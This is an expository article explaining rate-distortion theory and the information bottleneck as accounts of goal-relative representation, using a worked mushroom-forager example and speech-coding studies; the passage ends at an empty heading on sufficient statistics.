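# Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck as accounts of goal-relative representation

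## What does it mean to compress information for a purpose?

Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck come from information theory, the mathematical study of storing and transmitting data, and apply to any system that takes in more than it can keep. Rate-distortion theory gives the most compressed description of a signal that keeps errors below a set level, given a measure of how serious each error is. The information bottleneck gives the most compressed description that still predicts some other variable of interest. Psychologists, linguists and machine-learning researchers have used both theories to explain why a brain or an artificial neural network represents some parts of the world in detail and ignores others.

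A transcript of a recorded conversation keeps the words and drops the voices. A system that identifies speakers has to keep whatever makes a voice recognisable, and it has little use for the words. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used these two cases to argue that summarising a signal is a problem with no definite answer until someone defines what is relevant in the signal.

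Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) measured the contrast in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*. They compared two neural codes for speech, each of which emits one of 256 symbols (8 bits) fifty times a second, or 400 bits per second. They trained one code to transcribe speech and the other to reconstruct the audio features that HuBERT, a general-purpose speech model, extracts from a recording. They then used another network to generate speech from each code alone, and tested whether a speaker-verification system could match the result to the original speaker. The system's error rate was 0.5% on real recordings, 15.7% for the reconstruction code and 46.6% for the transcription code, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better generator might recover more of the voice, but tripling the generator's size did not recover it from the transcription code.

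It took both a purpose and a tight limit to produce something like a transcript. The transcription network had learned to find words, but its internal signal is much richer before it is reduced to 256 symbols, and that signal had room for the voice too. Speech generated from it revealed the speaker, with an error rate of only 8.6%. The reconstruction code had little room, but it was not trained to favour words.

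*What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (Wang, Qian and Yu, 2025) examined older systems built for the opposite purpose, which reduce an utterance to a list of numbers identifying the speaker. One of them averages a network's output over the whole utterance. Its summaries predicted the order of two phrases no better than chance and did not reliably show which words the speaker had used. Yet nearly 95% of the time, a simple classifier could tell from them which of 30 fixed sentences the speaker had read. The summaries also retained some information about the telephone handset used for the recording, which a speaker-identification system would do better without. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025), newer general-purpose speech models retain more about language, while specialised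 ones capture more about identity. Trained systems therefore tend to keep information that serves their purpose, but they don't discard all the rest.

The source X is what the system receives, here the recording. The representation T is the internal variable that stands in for X. An encoder p(t|x) produces T by giving the probability of each t for each x. The target variable Y is what T should be informative about, which is the words in one case and the speaker in the other. A representation is goal-relative if its content and resolution depend on what it will be used for.

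### Lossless and lossy compression

Compression can be lossless or lossy, and only lossy compression involves a purpose. The original can be recovered exactly from a zip file, which is lossless, but not from a jpeg image, which is lossy and takes less space than the original bitmap.

Lossless compression exploits predictability. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a string of 64 binary digits, three of them ones. Storing the string digit by digit takes 64 bits, while listing the positions of the three ones, at 6 bits each, takes 18. Telling apart 27 equally likely characters (the letters and the space) would take about 4.75 bits per character, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1.34 bits by Scarlett's figure. Every source has an entropy, the average number of bits below which no lossless scheme can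 compress it.

Lossy compression has no such lower limit, since one can always save another bit by throwing away another detail. It therefore needs an outside standard for which details can go. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses take in around a billion bits per second and that human behaviour expresses around ten. Its figure for a fast typist assumes 120 words a minute, five characters per word and about one bit per character. It ignores how hard and for how long the typist presses each key, because such variations "do not matter to the task at hand". Even measuring how much information gets through therefore requires deciding what the behaviour is for. A doctor looking for early signs of a tremor would count the force and duration of each keypress first, and would arrive at a different number.

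### The basic measures, in a world of mushrooms

We can define the measures using a small invented example in which every quantity is easy to compute. A forager meets mushrooms that are each brown or red, large or small, and on the left or right of the path. These three features are independent, and the two values of each are equally likely. Brown mushrooms are edible with probability 0.9 and red ones with probability 0.1, whatever their size or position. X is the full description of a mushroom, and Y is whether it is edible.

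Entropy, written H(X), is the average of log₂(1/p(x)) over the possible values of X. It measures uncertainty and roughly equals the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out X. Zheng and Meister illustrate the unit, the bit, with the game Twenty Questions, where twenty ideal questions yield 20 bits, enough to identify one thing among about a million. The mushroom has eight equally likely descriptions, so three questions are enough to identify the right one, and H(X) = 3 bits. Lossless compression can't shorten these descriptions, because no feature helps to predict another. Half of all mushrooms are edible, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

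Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one has seen X. Once the forager has seen a mushroom, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining entropy is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, where h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1−p) log₂(1/(1−p)). Scarlett points out that a particular observation can leave an observer less certain than before, although observation cannot do so on average.

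Mutual information is the difference between the two: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it comes out the same in both directions. For the mushrooms,

I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

A forager who observes everything visible therefore resolves just over half of the uncertainty about what is safe to eat, and the rest is due to chance.

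Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q), with the average taken under P. It is the average number of extra bits per symbol that a code designed for Q uses when the true distribution is P. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P). Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, use divergence to explain information as the size of the change in belief that an observation causes. Before looking, the forager gives even odds that a mushroom is edible. Seeing a brown cap moves the odds to 0.9 against 0.1, and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. A red cap produces a change of the same size in the other direction, so the average change is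 also 0.531 bits. The average change in belief always equals the mutual information between the observation and what the belief is about, here cap color and edibility.

Under the data-processing inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) whenever T depends on Y only through X. Processing X can therefore lose information about Y but cannot add any. Suppose the forager notes only the colour and misremembers it one time in ten. Memory and edibility then agree 82% of the time. The information about edibility falls from 0.531 to 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits, and later reasoning from the faulty memory cannot recover the difference.

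All 0.531 bits of information about edibility come from colour. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information in all three features equals the information in colour plus whatever size and position add once the colour is known. In this world they add nothing, because brown mushrooms are equally likely to be edible whatever their size and position, and the same is true of red ones. The table shows the rate of each possible memory and how much information it gives about edibility. The rate, I(X;T), is the information that a representation T carries about its source X. A system's capacity is the highest rate it can sustain.

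| What the forager keeps | Rate, I(X;T), in bits | Information about edibility, I(T;Y), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, size and side | 3 | 0.531 |
| Colour and size | 2 | 0.531 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.531 |
| Colour, misremembered one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Size and side | 2 | 0 |

A forager who remembers only a mushroom's colour has discarded two thirds of the source but nothing that bears on whether the mushroom is edible. This compression is lossless for judging edibility, although it is heavily lossy for redrawing the mushroom. If the forager wanted to find the same mushroom again tomorrow, remembering its colour would not be enough, because the forager would also need to know which side of the path to search.

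### Where relevance comes from

Colour, size and side each contribute one bit to the mushroom's entropy, H(X), so nothing in it singles out colour. This equal treatment was deliberate. Claude Shannon founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which defines the problem as reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately", a message selected at another. Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but held that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone network has to carry whatever people choose to say, so its designers need to know which messages are possible and how probable they are, but not what they mean. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, the mathematician Warren Weaver explained to general readers that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can carry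 exactly the same information. He cautioned that this does not imply that the engineering has no bearing on meaning.

Half a century later, Tishby and colleagues took up that possibility. They argued that lossy compression already contains a notion of relevance, because whoever compresses with loss must decide which losses count. Rate-distortion theory expresses this decision as a distortion function d(x,t), which measures how poorly t represents x. They objected that the theory takes this function as given, so an arbitrary choice of distortion is an arbitrary choice of features. For speech, nobody knows the right function, since it depends on the listener's auditory system and the sounds the listener grew up with. But people often have a second variable recorded alongside the first, such as transcripts for a set of recordings. The information bottleneck method makes that second variable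 the target and seeks a short description of the first, X, that conveys as much as possible about it.

This is an advantage because examples of Y are usually easier to get than a rating of how bad every possible error would be. But someone still has to choose Y, so relevance does not depend on the signal alone. In the same set of speech recordings, different information is relevant when Y is the transcript than when Y is the speaker's name.

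### Omission, resolution and falsehood

People who say a mind or machine represents the world "according to its goals" may mean different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that a representation leaves out information that is irrelevant to every goal. The forager who keeps only colour is an example. The transcription code nearly is too, since the speaker-verification system could recover almost nothing about the voice from it. What can be left out depends heavily on which goals the system has. A forager who only eats can forget the side of the path, but one who must also find the way home may need to remember it, and a system with many goals may have little it can safely drop.

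A stronger claim, about resolution, is that the system represents several things and gives finer detail to those that matter more. Suppose the forager also sells mushrooms by size and has a memory capacity of 1.5 bits. Mistakes about colour are dangerous, while mistakes about size cost pennies, so the forager should record colour faithfully and size roughly. Human vision at least outwardly resembles this arrangement. Zheng and Meister note that sharpness and colour detail fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and people can point that centre at whatever they want to examine.

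A representation can omit information without being false about what it does represent. The boldest claim about goal-relative representations, that they are false about what they do represent, therefore does not follow from omission alone. A memory that holds only colour contains no information about size, but that is not an error. Omission can lead to error when something downstream fills the gap. For example, the network that generates speech from the transcription code has to supply a voice, and the voice it supplies is not the speaker's. People likewise feel that they see the whole scene sharply, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion.

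Mutual information does not show whether a representation is false. If the forager's memory stored "red" for every brown mushroom and "brown" for every red one, I(T;Y) would still be 0.531 bits, because a consistent swap loses no information. A representation can be called false only once it is clear what it stands for, and finding that out usually requires looking at how the system uses it. A forager who believes that all red mushrooms are poisonous is wrong, since one in ten is edible. But if the forager eats only mushrooms that are more likely edible than not, this false belief leads to the same meals as the true belief that nine in ten are poisonous.

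We also need to distinguish ordinary mistakes from falsehoods that a goal encourages. Torres and colleagues found that the transcription code got more words wrong than the reconstruction code at the same rate, 2.7% against 1.1%, even though its only purpose was to preserve the words. After inspecting examples, they traced most of the errors to the encoder, which confused sounds in fast or unfamiliar speech, so that the generator produced plausible speech with the wrong words. Those are false representations, but they didn't help with the task. A trained encoder need not be the best one its capacity allows. Evidence that purpose itself causes falsehoods would have to show errors biased in the direction the goal rewards. For example, a forager for whom poison is far worse than a missed meal should mistake brown for red more often than red for brown in poor light, whereas poor eyesight alone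 would cause both errors equally often.

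## How does rate-distortion theory decide what to discard?

Rate-distortion theory starts with a number for how bad each possible mistake is, such as the forager's two mistakes about colour. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, arranged these numbers in a matrix, with one entry for each pair of original and reproduced letters. This matrix is the distortion function d(x,t).

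### The rate-distortion function

The rate-distortion function is the lowest achievable rate at each level of average distortion:

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders p(t|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

Rate-distortion theory minimises I(X;T), the information that a representation T carries about its source X, while a separate limit on distortion protects quality. Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* that I(X;T) is the rate of the code because everything T reveals about X had to come through the encoder. R(D) never rises as D increases, because a looser limit allows more encoders. It is also convex, so each further unit of tolerated distortion saves fewer bits than the one before.

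The simplest case is a fair coin, or equally a mushroom that is brown or red with equal probability. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a right answer 0, so that the average distortion is the error rate. The source has 1 bit of entropy, so I(X;T) = 1 − H(X|T). For someone who knows T, the only uncertainty left about X is whether T is wrong. If T is wrong at most a fraction D of the time, with D no greater than one half, this uncertainty is at most h(D). No encoder can therefore have a rate below 1 − h(D), and an encoder that reverses the true value at random with probability D has exactly that rate. Hence

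R(D) = 1 − h(D).

At D = 0.1 this is 0.531 bits, so accepting one error in ten cuts the rate by nearly half. The forager who misremembers colour one time in ten therefore uses the least memory possible for that error rate.

Shannon's theorem connects this formula to actual codes. Suppose an encoder waits for a long run of independent events from the source and encodes them together as a block. Some code can then bring the average distortion as close to D as one likes at any rate above R(D), but no code can keep it to D at a rate below R(D).

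Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove that codes with average distortion D can approach a rate of R(D) bits per event but cannot go below it. To prove the first part, they fill a codebook with random sequences of representations. Each sequence has a probability of about 2^(−nI(X;T)) of matching a given block of n events well, so a codebook with slightly more than 2^(nI(X;T)) entries will almost always contain a good match. The encoder stores only the index of that match, which takes about I(X;T) bits per event. To prove the second part, they note that an index of nR bits can carry at most nR bits of information about the block. Because R(D) is convex, keeping the average distortion to D requires at least nR(D) bits.

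### The best encoder

To find the best encoder, we can combine rate and distortion into one quantity and minimise it:

I(X;T) + β × (average distortion).

The trade-off parameter β sets how heavily distortion counts against rate. The algebra is simplest with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (1 nat is 1.443 bits). For each x, the encoder's contribution to the total is the sum over t of

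p(t|x) × [ln(p(t|x)/p(t)) + βd(x,t)].

Hold p(t) fixed, require the probabilities p(t|x) to add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each of them to zero. The expression in square brackets must then have the same value for every t. Rearranging gives

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βd(x,t)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The best encoder therefore starts with each representation's overall probability, p(t), and reduces it exponentially with the representation's distortion for x. Mistakes with low distortion are more common than those with high distortion. Mistakes also tend towards representations that are common overall, because p(t) multiplies the whole expression. The law of generalisation in psychology has a similar exponential form.

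The same parameter, β, also determines the slope of the curve, which Tishby and colleagues give as −β. At the minimum, a tiny change to the encoder leaves the total unchanged, so any reduction in rate must equal β times the added distortion. In the coin example, the ratio of wrong to right answers is exp(−β). At D = 0.1 this ratio is 1 to 9, so β = ln 9 = 2.20 nats, or 3.17 bits, per unit of distortion. Letting the error rate rise from 10% to 11% therefore saves about 0.03 bits. Reducing it from 1% to zero takes 0.08 bits, more than twice as much, because the curve is steepest near zero error.

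### Computing the encoder step by step

The formula for the encoder contains p(t), which itself depends on the encoder. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found a way round this in 1972. Their algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Choose a value of β and guess p(t), for example by making all representations equally likely.
2. Compute p(t|x) from the exponential formula.
3. Recompute p(t) as the average of p(t|x) over the source.
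4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then calculate the rate and the distortion.

This gives one point on the curve, and other values of β give the rest. No step can increase the total of rate and distortion, and the process converges to the minimum total. In Krishnamachari's examples with a biased coin, the process typically reached the limit of the computer's precision within 20 to 50 rounds.

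Suppose that, for the forager, storing a red mushroom as brown has a distortion of 3 and storing a brown one as red has a distortion of 1. Set β to ln 4, so that each unit of distortion divides the weight of a representation by four. If "red" and "brown" start with equal shares of memory, the forager stores a brown mushroom as red with probability 0.2 and a red one as brown with probability 0.015. The memory then holds "brown" 41% of the time. Putting that figure back into the formula lowers the share to 37%, and with further repetition it settles at 34%. By then the forager stores 33% of brown mushrooms as red, but only 0.8% of red ones as brown.

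This memory has a rate of 0.44 bits and an average distortion of 0.175. A memory with the same rate that made both mistakes equally often would be wrong 13% of the time, with an average distortion of 0.26. The first memory is wrong more often, 17% of the time, but its average distortion is a third lower because it makes the less serious mistake more often. Even the best possible encoder can therefore bias errors in the safer direction, simply because its capacity is limited and one mistake is worse than the other.

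The algorithm needs the set of available representations as input, which here was just "brown" and "red". Tishby and colleagues point out that it finds the best way to assign events to a given set, but does not find the best set. Searching for the best set as well is harder, and in general has no unique solution.

### Dividing capacity among several features

Most representations have to cover more than one feature. Suppose the forager now measures each mushroom's freshness, size and sheen on continuous scales. These features are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. The distortion is a weighted sum of the squared errors, with a weight of 4 for freshness, 1 for size, and 0 for sheen, which makes no difference to anything the forager does.

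For one such feature, Cover and Thomas show that R bits can reduce the average squared error from 1 to 2 to the power −2R, and no further. Each bit therefore cuts the error to a quarter. What remains is to divide the bits. Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, give the solution for any set of weights. For each feature with positive weight w,

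squared error = min(1, θ/w), and bits = max(0, ½ log₂(w/θ)).

The number θ is the same for all features and falls as capacity grows. Engineers call θ the water level and the method reverse water-filling.

There is a common level because the next small amount of capacity helps most where the remaining weighted error is largest. The weighted error starts at 4 for freshness and 1 for size, so freshness gets all the capacity at first. One bit brings the weighted error in freshness down to 1, level with size. After that, the two share each further bit equally, and their weighted errors fall together. Sheen starts with a weighted error of 0, so giving it capacity never helps.

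| Capacity, in bits | Freshness (weight 4) | Size (weight 1) | Sheen (weight 0) | Freshness's share | Total weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 55% | 0.004 |

With little capacity, the forager has no information about size, although size matters. With more capacity, the shares of freshness and size become more equal, but freshness still gets exactly one bit more, so its typical error is always half that of size. The irrelevant feature still gets nothing at 10 bits. A system with high capacity could therefore divide it almost equally among the features that matter to its goal and still ignore everything else. Dividing capacity without regard to the goal is wasteful. Spreading 2 bits evenly over all three features would leave a weighted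 error of 1.98, hardly better than using 1 bit for freshness alone.

The pattern also holds beyond these weights. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) proves that only the component with the largest variance receives any rate at high enough distortion, while all components share one water level at low enough distortion. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026) extends the principle to grids of data whose regions have different statistics, where the best allocation equalises the rate saved per extra unit of distortion across all regions that receive any rate.

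Those results also show that a feature's allocation depends on both its importance and how much it varies. In general, the starting weighted error is the weight times the variance, so a minor feature that varies widely can get more bits than a major one that hardly changes. A feature that never changes gets no bits, however vital it is, because the rest of the system can assume its value. A feature's absence from a representation is therefore not good evidence that it doesn't matter.

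*SPECTRA* (2026) uses the same calculation to compress a language model's cache, the store of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. After a change of coordinates, the method gives more bits to coordinates with high variance and drops some low-variance ones. Its formula weights all squared errors equally, so this step discards the coordinates that vary least, which may not be the ones that matter least to the model's answers.

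Harbuzova and colleagues study a case where the error weights do reflect use. A neural network multiplies its stored parameters by incoming signals, so errors in a parameter matter more if the signals it multiplies are usually large. The ideal codebook depends on those signals, but hardware designers have to fix the codebook in advance. They proved that, for long enough lists of Gaussian parameters, a single codebook can serve every possible set of error weights with at most 0.11 extra bits per parameter, though the proof does not show how to construct it. The encoder must still know the error weights to pick the right entry. A system could therefore have a set of internal states that appears neutral between goals and still choose among those states according to its goal.

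### Single events and long blocks

R(D) is a lower limit on the rate, which codes approach by encoding many events together, even when the events are independent. An animal often has to encode one event and act on it before the next arrives, so it may need a much higher rate than R(D) for the same distortion.

Krishnamachari gives the example of storing two fair coin flips in 1 bit, or half a bit per flip. The best code gets a quarter of the flips wrong on average, for instance by recording one flip and guessing the other. When long blocks of flips are coded together, the same error rate requires only 0.189 bits per flip. Cover and Thomas make a similar comparison for a Gaussian feature of variance 1. One bit about a single value can record only which side of the average it falls on, which leaves a squared error of 0.363. When long blocks of values are coded together, one bit per value reduces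 the error to 0.25.

The excess over R(D) shrinks slowly as blocks get longer. Kostina and Verdú's formula in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011) implies that halving it takes blocks four times as long. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the code is allowed an error rate of 10%, which it may exceed on one block in ten. Coming within 10% of R(D) then takes blocks of about 300 flips, and coming within 1% takes about 30,000.

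Short blocks can also change what a system discards. Suppose the forager has 2 bits for each mushroom and must encode each feature separately, in whole bits. Using both bits for freshness leaves a squared error of about 0.118 in freshness and a total weighted error of 1.47. Using one bit for freshness and one for size leaves a total weighted error of 1.82. Important features still tend to get more bits, but the exact split changes. The forager should ignore size completely, whereas the ideal allocation gives it half a bit.

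Encoding one event at a time can work as well as encoding long blocks. A one-bit memory cell that flips its contents at random one time in ten has a capacity of 0.531 bits. Storing each mushroom's colour directly in the cell gives an error rate of 10%, the lowest that this capacity allows. More complex coding wouldn't help, because the cell's noise already produces the same pattern of errors as the best encoder. Whether the long-block limit is a fair standard for an organism therefore depends on its hardware as well as on how long it can wait.

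### How irrelevant information survives

In the example, sheen got no capacity and was independent of the other features, so the representation contained no information about it. Suppose instead that sheen has a correlation of 0.8 with freshness. The best 2-bit encoder stays the same and still does not use sheen. But the stored freshness now helps predict sheen, so the representation contains about 0.59 bits of information about sheen without using extra capacity. Finding information about an irrelevant feature in a representation therefore does not show that the system allocated capacity to that feature.

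Correlation also matters when both features are relevant. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) reviews the classical solution for Gaussian features whose squared errors count equally. The solution first replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, then divides the bits among those combinations. For example, if two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their scaled sum has a variance of 1.8 and their scaled difference a variance of 0.2. Up to about 1.58 bits, all the capacity goes to the sum. The system then represents what the two features have in common but not how they differ, so a researcher looking for a separate code for each feature would not find one.

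A system can also keep irrelevant information because it has room for it. If a forager needs only a mushroom's colour but has a 3-bit memory with no penalty for using it, storing size and side as well does no harm. The minimum in the definition of R(D) selects the encoder that keeps the least information within the distortion limit, but an actual system has no pressure to encode that way unless capacity is short or each bit carries a penalty.

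In the Gaussian example, however, sheen got nothing even at 10 bits, because another bit could always be used to record a relevant continuous feature more precisely. The benefit soon becomes trivial. The first bit reduces the forager's weighted error by 3, and the eleventh reduces it by 0.002. A slightly imperfect learning process could therefore use the eleventh bit for sheen with almost no penalty. The prediction that irrelevant detail disappears thus becomes weaker as a system's spare capacity increases.

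### Where the distortion function comes from

Everything so far takes the distortion function as given. Researchers often choose one for mathematical convenience, most commonly squared error. Cover and Thomas note that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although a listener would hear almost no difference. A code that minimised this error would use capacity to preserve exact timing that no listener needs. One remedy is to derive distortion from utility, by measuring how much worse off a decision-maker is for acting on t when the truth is x.

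Communications engineers now often begin with the task when they design a system. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods by which robots, vehicles and other agents send each other only what helps with a shared objective. In one drone-control study it describes, filtering out redundant commands cut the data transmitted by more than 60% without making control less effective.

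In *On the Rate-Distortion Theory for Task-Specific Semantic Communication*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared measures of distortion for different tasks. They kept a limit on squared error and added a second limit on how far the overall distribution of the outputs could differ from the source's. In their tests on images, Kullback–Leibler divergence gave more accurate classification, while the same divergence with its two arguments swapped gave better-looking generated images. The squared-error limit is still necessary because outputs can have the right overall frequencies and be wrong in every individual case. They also acknowledge that some tasks, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), don't fit their framework.

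Engineers can choose the distortion function because they choose the task. Scientists who study a brain or a trained network have to infer it, and it is easy to infer too much. The formula for the best encoder also works in reverse. Take any encoder at all, however poor, and define the cost of representing x by t as

d(x,t) = −(1/β) ln(p(t|x)/p(t)),

plus any amount that depends only on x, which can keep the costs from being negative. Substituting this into the formula gives back the encoder one started with, and it also satisfies the remaining conditions for a minimum. Every encoder is therefore optimal for some distortion function. A forager who remembered only sheen would be optimal under costs that made sheen all-important. To show that a system discards what matters least to it, researchers need evidence about what matters to it that does not come from what it discards.

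## How does the information bottleneck define what is relevant?

Tishby and colleagues objected to choosing a distortion function by hand, so they designed the information bottleneck to derive it from data. The method requires the joint distribution p(x,y), the probability of each source value occurring together with each target value. We could estimate it from a record of which mushrooms turned out to be edible.

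### The objective

The method seeks the encoder p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The information bottleneck favours encoders with a low rate, I(X;T), and high information about the target, I(T;Y). The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of rate one bit about the target is worth. As β grows, the best representation becomes more detailed. When β is at most 1, an empty representation is best for any source and target, because no representation contains more information about Y than about X.

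T may depend on Y only through X, so p(t|x,y) = p(t|x). The forager can look at a mushroom but has no separate access to whether it is edible. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, contrast this condition with hidden-variable models, in which T accounts for the whole connection between X and Y. The bottleneck requires no assumption about how the data were generated. T is only a summary of X, and it may lose much of the information X carries about Y.

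### How the distortion function emerges

Someone who knows X learns nothing more about Y from T, because T came from X. The chain rule therefore splits the information that X gives about Y into the part that T keeps and the part that T loses:

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The lost part has a simple form. An observer who sees x gives each y the probability p(y|x), while an observer who has only t gives it the probability p(y|t). The average divergence between these two predictions, D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), equals I(X;Y|T). Substituting this into the objective gives

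I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) = I(X;T) + β × (average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) − βI(X;Y).

No encoder can change the last term. The rest is the rate-distortion objective from the previous section, with

d(x,t) = D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived this distortion function from the objective rather than assuming it. Two mushrooms are similar under this function if they support similar predictions about edibility, however different they look.

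The new distortion function differs from an ordinary one in that it depends on the encoder. The prediction p(y|t) is an average over all the values of x that share the representation t, so it shifts whenever the encoder assigns them differently. Fortunately, this average is also the prediction with the lowest average divergence for a given encoder. At the minimum, a tiny shift in p(y|t) therefore makes no difference, and the earlier derivation of the best encoder works as if d(x,t) were fixed. With divergence in nats, the solution satisfies three equations at once:

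p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βD(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summing over x

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), summing over x.

Tishby and colleagues call these equations self-consistent because each one uses the results of the others. The equations also determine what each representation stands for. In the previous section, "brown" and "red" were inputs to the calculation. Here, t starts as an arbitrary label, and what it predicts depends on which mushrooms share it.

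### The algorithm and its local optima

The equations lead to an extended version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Choose β and the number of values that T can take, and start with a random encoder.
2. Compute p(t) and p(y|t) from the encoder.
3. Compute the divergence for every pair of x and t, and use it to recompute the encoder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No step can increase the objective, so the process converges. The ordinary Blahut–Arimoto algorithm always reaches the minimum, but Zaidi, Estella-Aguerri and Shamai (2020) warn in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* that the bottleneck version may reach only a local optimum, an encoder that small changes cannot improve although a very different one would be better. This can happen because the bottleneck objective is convex in each of the three distributions separately, but not in all of them together.

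A third colour of mushroom shows how this happens. Suppose brown, yellow and red mushrooms are equally common and are edible with probabilities 0.9, 0.45 and 0.1. The forager's memory has two states, and β is 20. From some starting points the algorithm groups yellow with red, which keeps 0.277 bits about edibility. From others it groups yellow with brown, which keeps 0.236 bits at the same rate. It stays with this second grouping because yellow's probability of being edible is closer to the average for yellow and brown than to the probability for red. An encoder that starts out independent of X never changes, because every t then gives the same prediction.

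The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best result. Strouse and Schwab, in *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, report that in practice the starting point did not seem to affect the solution. That may be true of many problems, but the yellow mushroom example shows that the starting point can affect the solution even in a very small one.

### The mushroom world

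In the original world of brown and red mushrooms, edibility depends only on colour. All four kinds of brown mushroom have the same p(y|x), so any given t has the same divergence from each of them. The best encoder therefore treats them alike and ignores size and side, even though nobody labelled those features irrelevant.

Armstrong (2026) proves more generally, in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, that replacing X with any summary Z that keeps all the information about Y leaves the best achievable trade-off unchanged at every β. We can therefore treat colour as the whole source in the forager's case. An encoder that also uses other details of X wastes exactly I(X;T|Z) bits, the information that T carries about X beyond what is in Z. A forager who remembers size as well as colour wastes 1 bit.

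Storing colour perfectly has a rate of 1 bit and keeps all 0.531 relevant bits. To use less than 1 bit, the best encoder copies the colour and gets it wrong at random with some probability q. Zaidi and colleagues give the solution for this kind of problem, which here becomes

I(X;T) = 1 − h(q), and I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8q).

Putting this encoder into the self-consistent equations gives the β at which each error rate is best.

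| β | Errors in remembering colour | Rate, in bits | Information about edibility, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.56 | 50% (empty memory) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 30% | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| 1.66 | 20% | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2.72 | 1% | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| no limit | 0% | 1 | 0.531 |

The figure 0.531 appears twice by coincidence, because the forager's memory and the link between colour and edibility both fail one time in ten.

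As the rate rises, each additional bit of rate adds less relevant information. The gain is about 0.64 bits about edibility per bit of rate when the rate is near zero, but only 0.531 when averaged over the first full bit. The figure 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the correlation between colour and edibility. If one relevant bit is weighted as equal to less than 1/0.64, or about 1.56, bits of rate, the best memory stores nothing.

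Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied this threshold in general. It equals 1 if Y is an exact function of X, and it rises as the relationship between them gets noisier. They trained neural networks on an approximate version of the objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20% of the labels. The mushroom formula gives a threshold of 1/0.36, or 2.78, but the networks did no better than guessing when β was below 3.25. In related tests, smaller networks needed a higher β than larger ones. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the labels are, in effect, noisier for a network too limited to separate the classes. For a set of colour photographs, they predicted a threshold of 1.0483 and observed 1.048. A representation can therefore be empty even when the source contains relevant information, because β may be too low for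 the representation to keep it.

With several features, there can be several thresholds. Suppose the forager wants to predict a mushroom's taste and price from its freshness and size. Taste has a correlation of 0.9 with freshness, and price has a correlation of 0.5 with size. All the variables are Gaussian, and the two pairs are independent of each other. In the solution that Zaidi and colleagues describe, the representation includes a feature once β passes 1 divided by the square of that feature's correlation with the variable it predicts. The threshold is 1.23 for freshness and 4 for size, and when β reaches 4, freshness already takes up 1.84 bits.

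Freshness also received all the capacity at first in reverse water-filling, where a feature's share depended on its variance. In the bottleneck, a feature's share depends only on how well it predicts the target, so measuring size in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies its variance by a hundred, does not change the solution.

### Sufficient statistics

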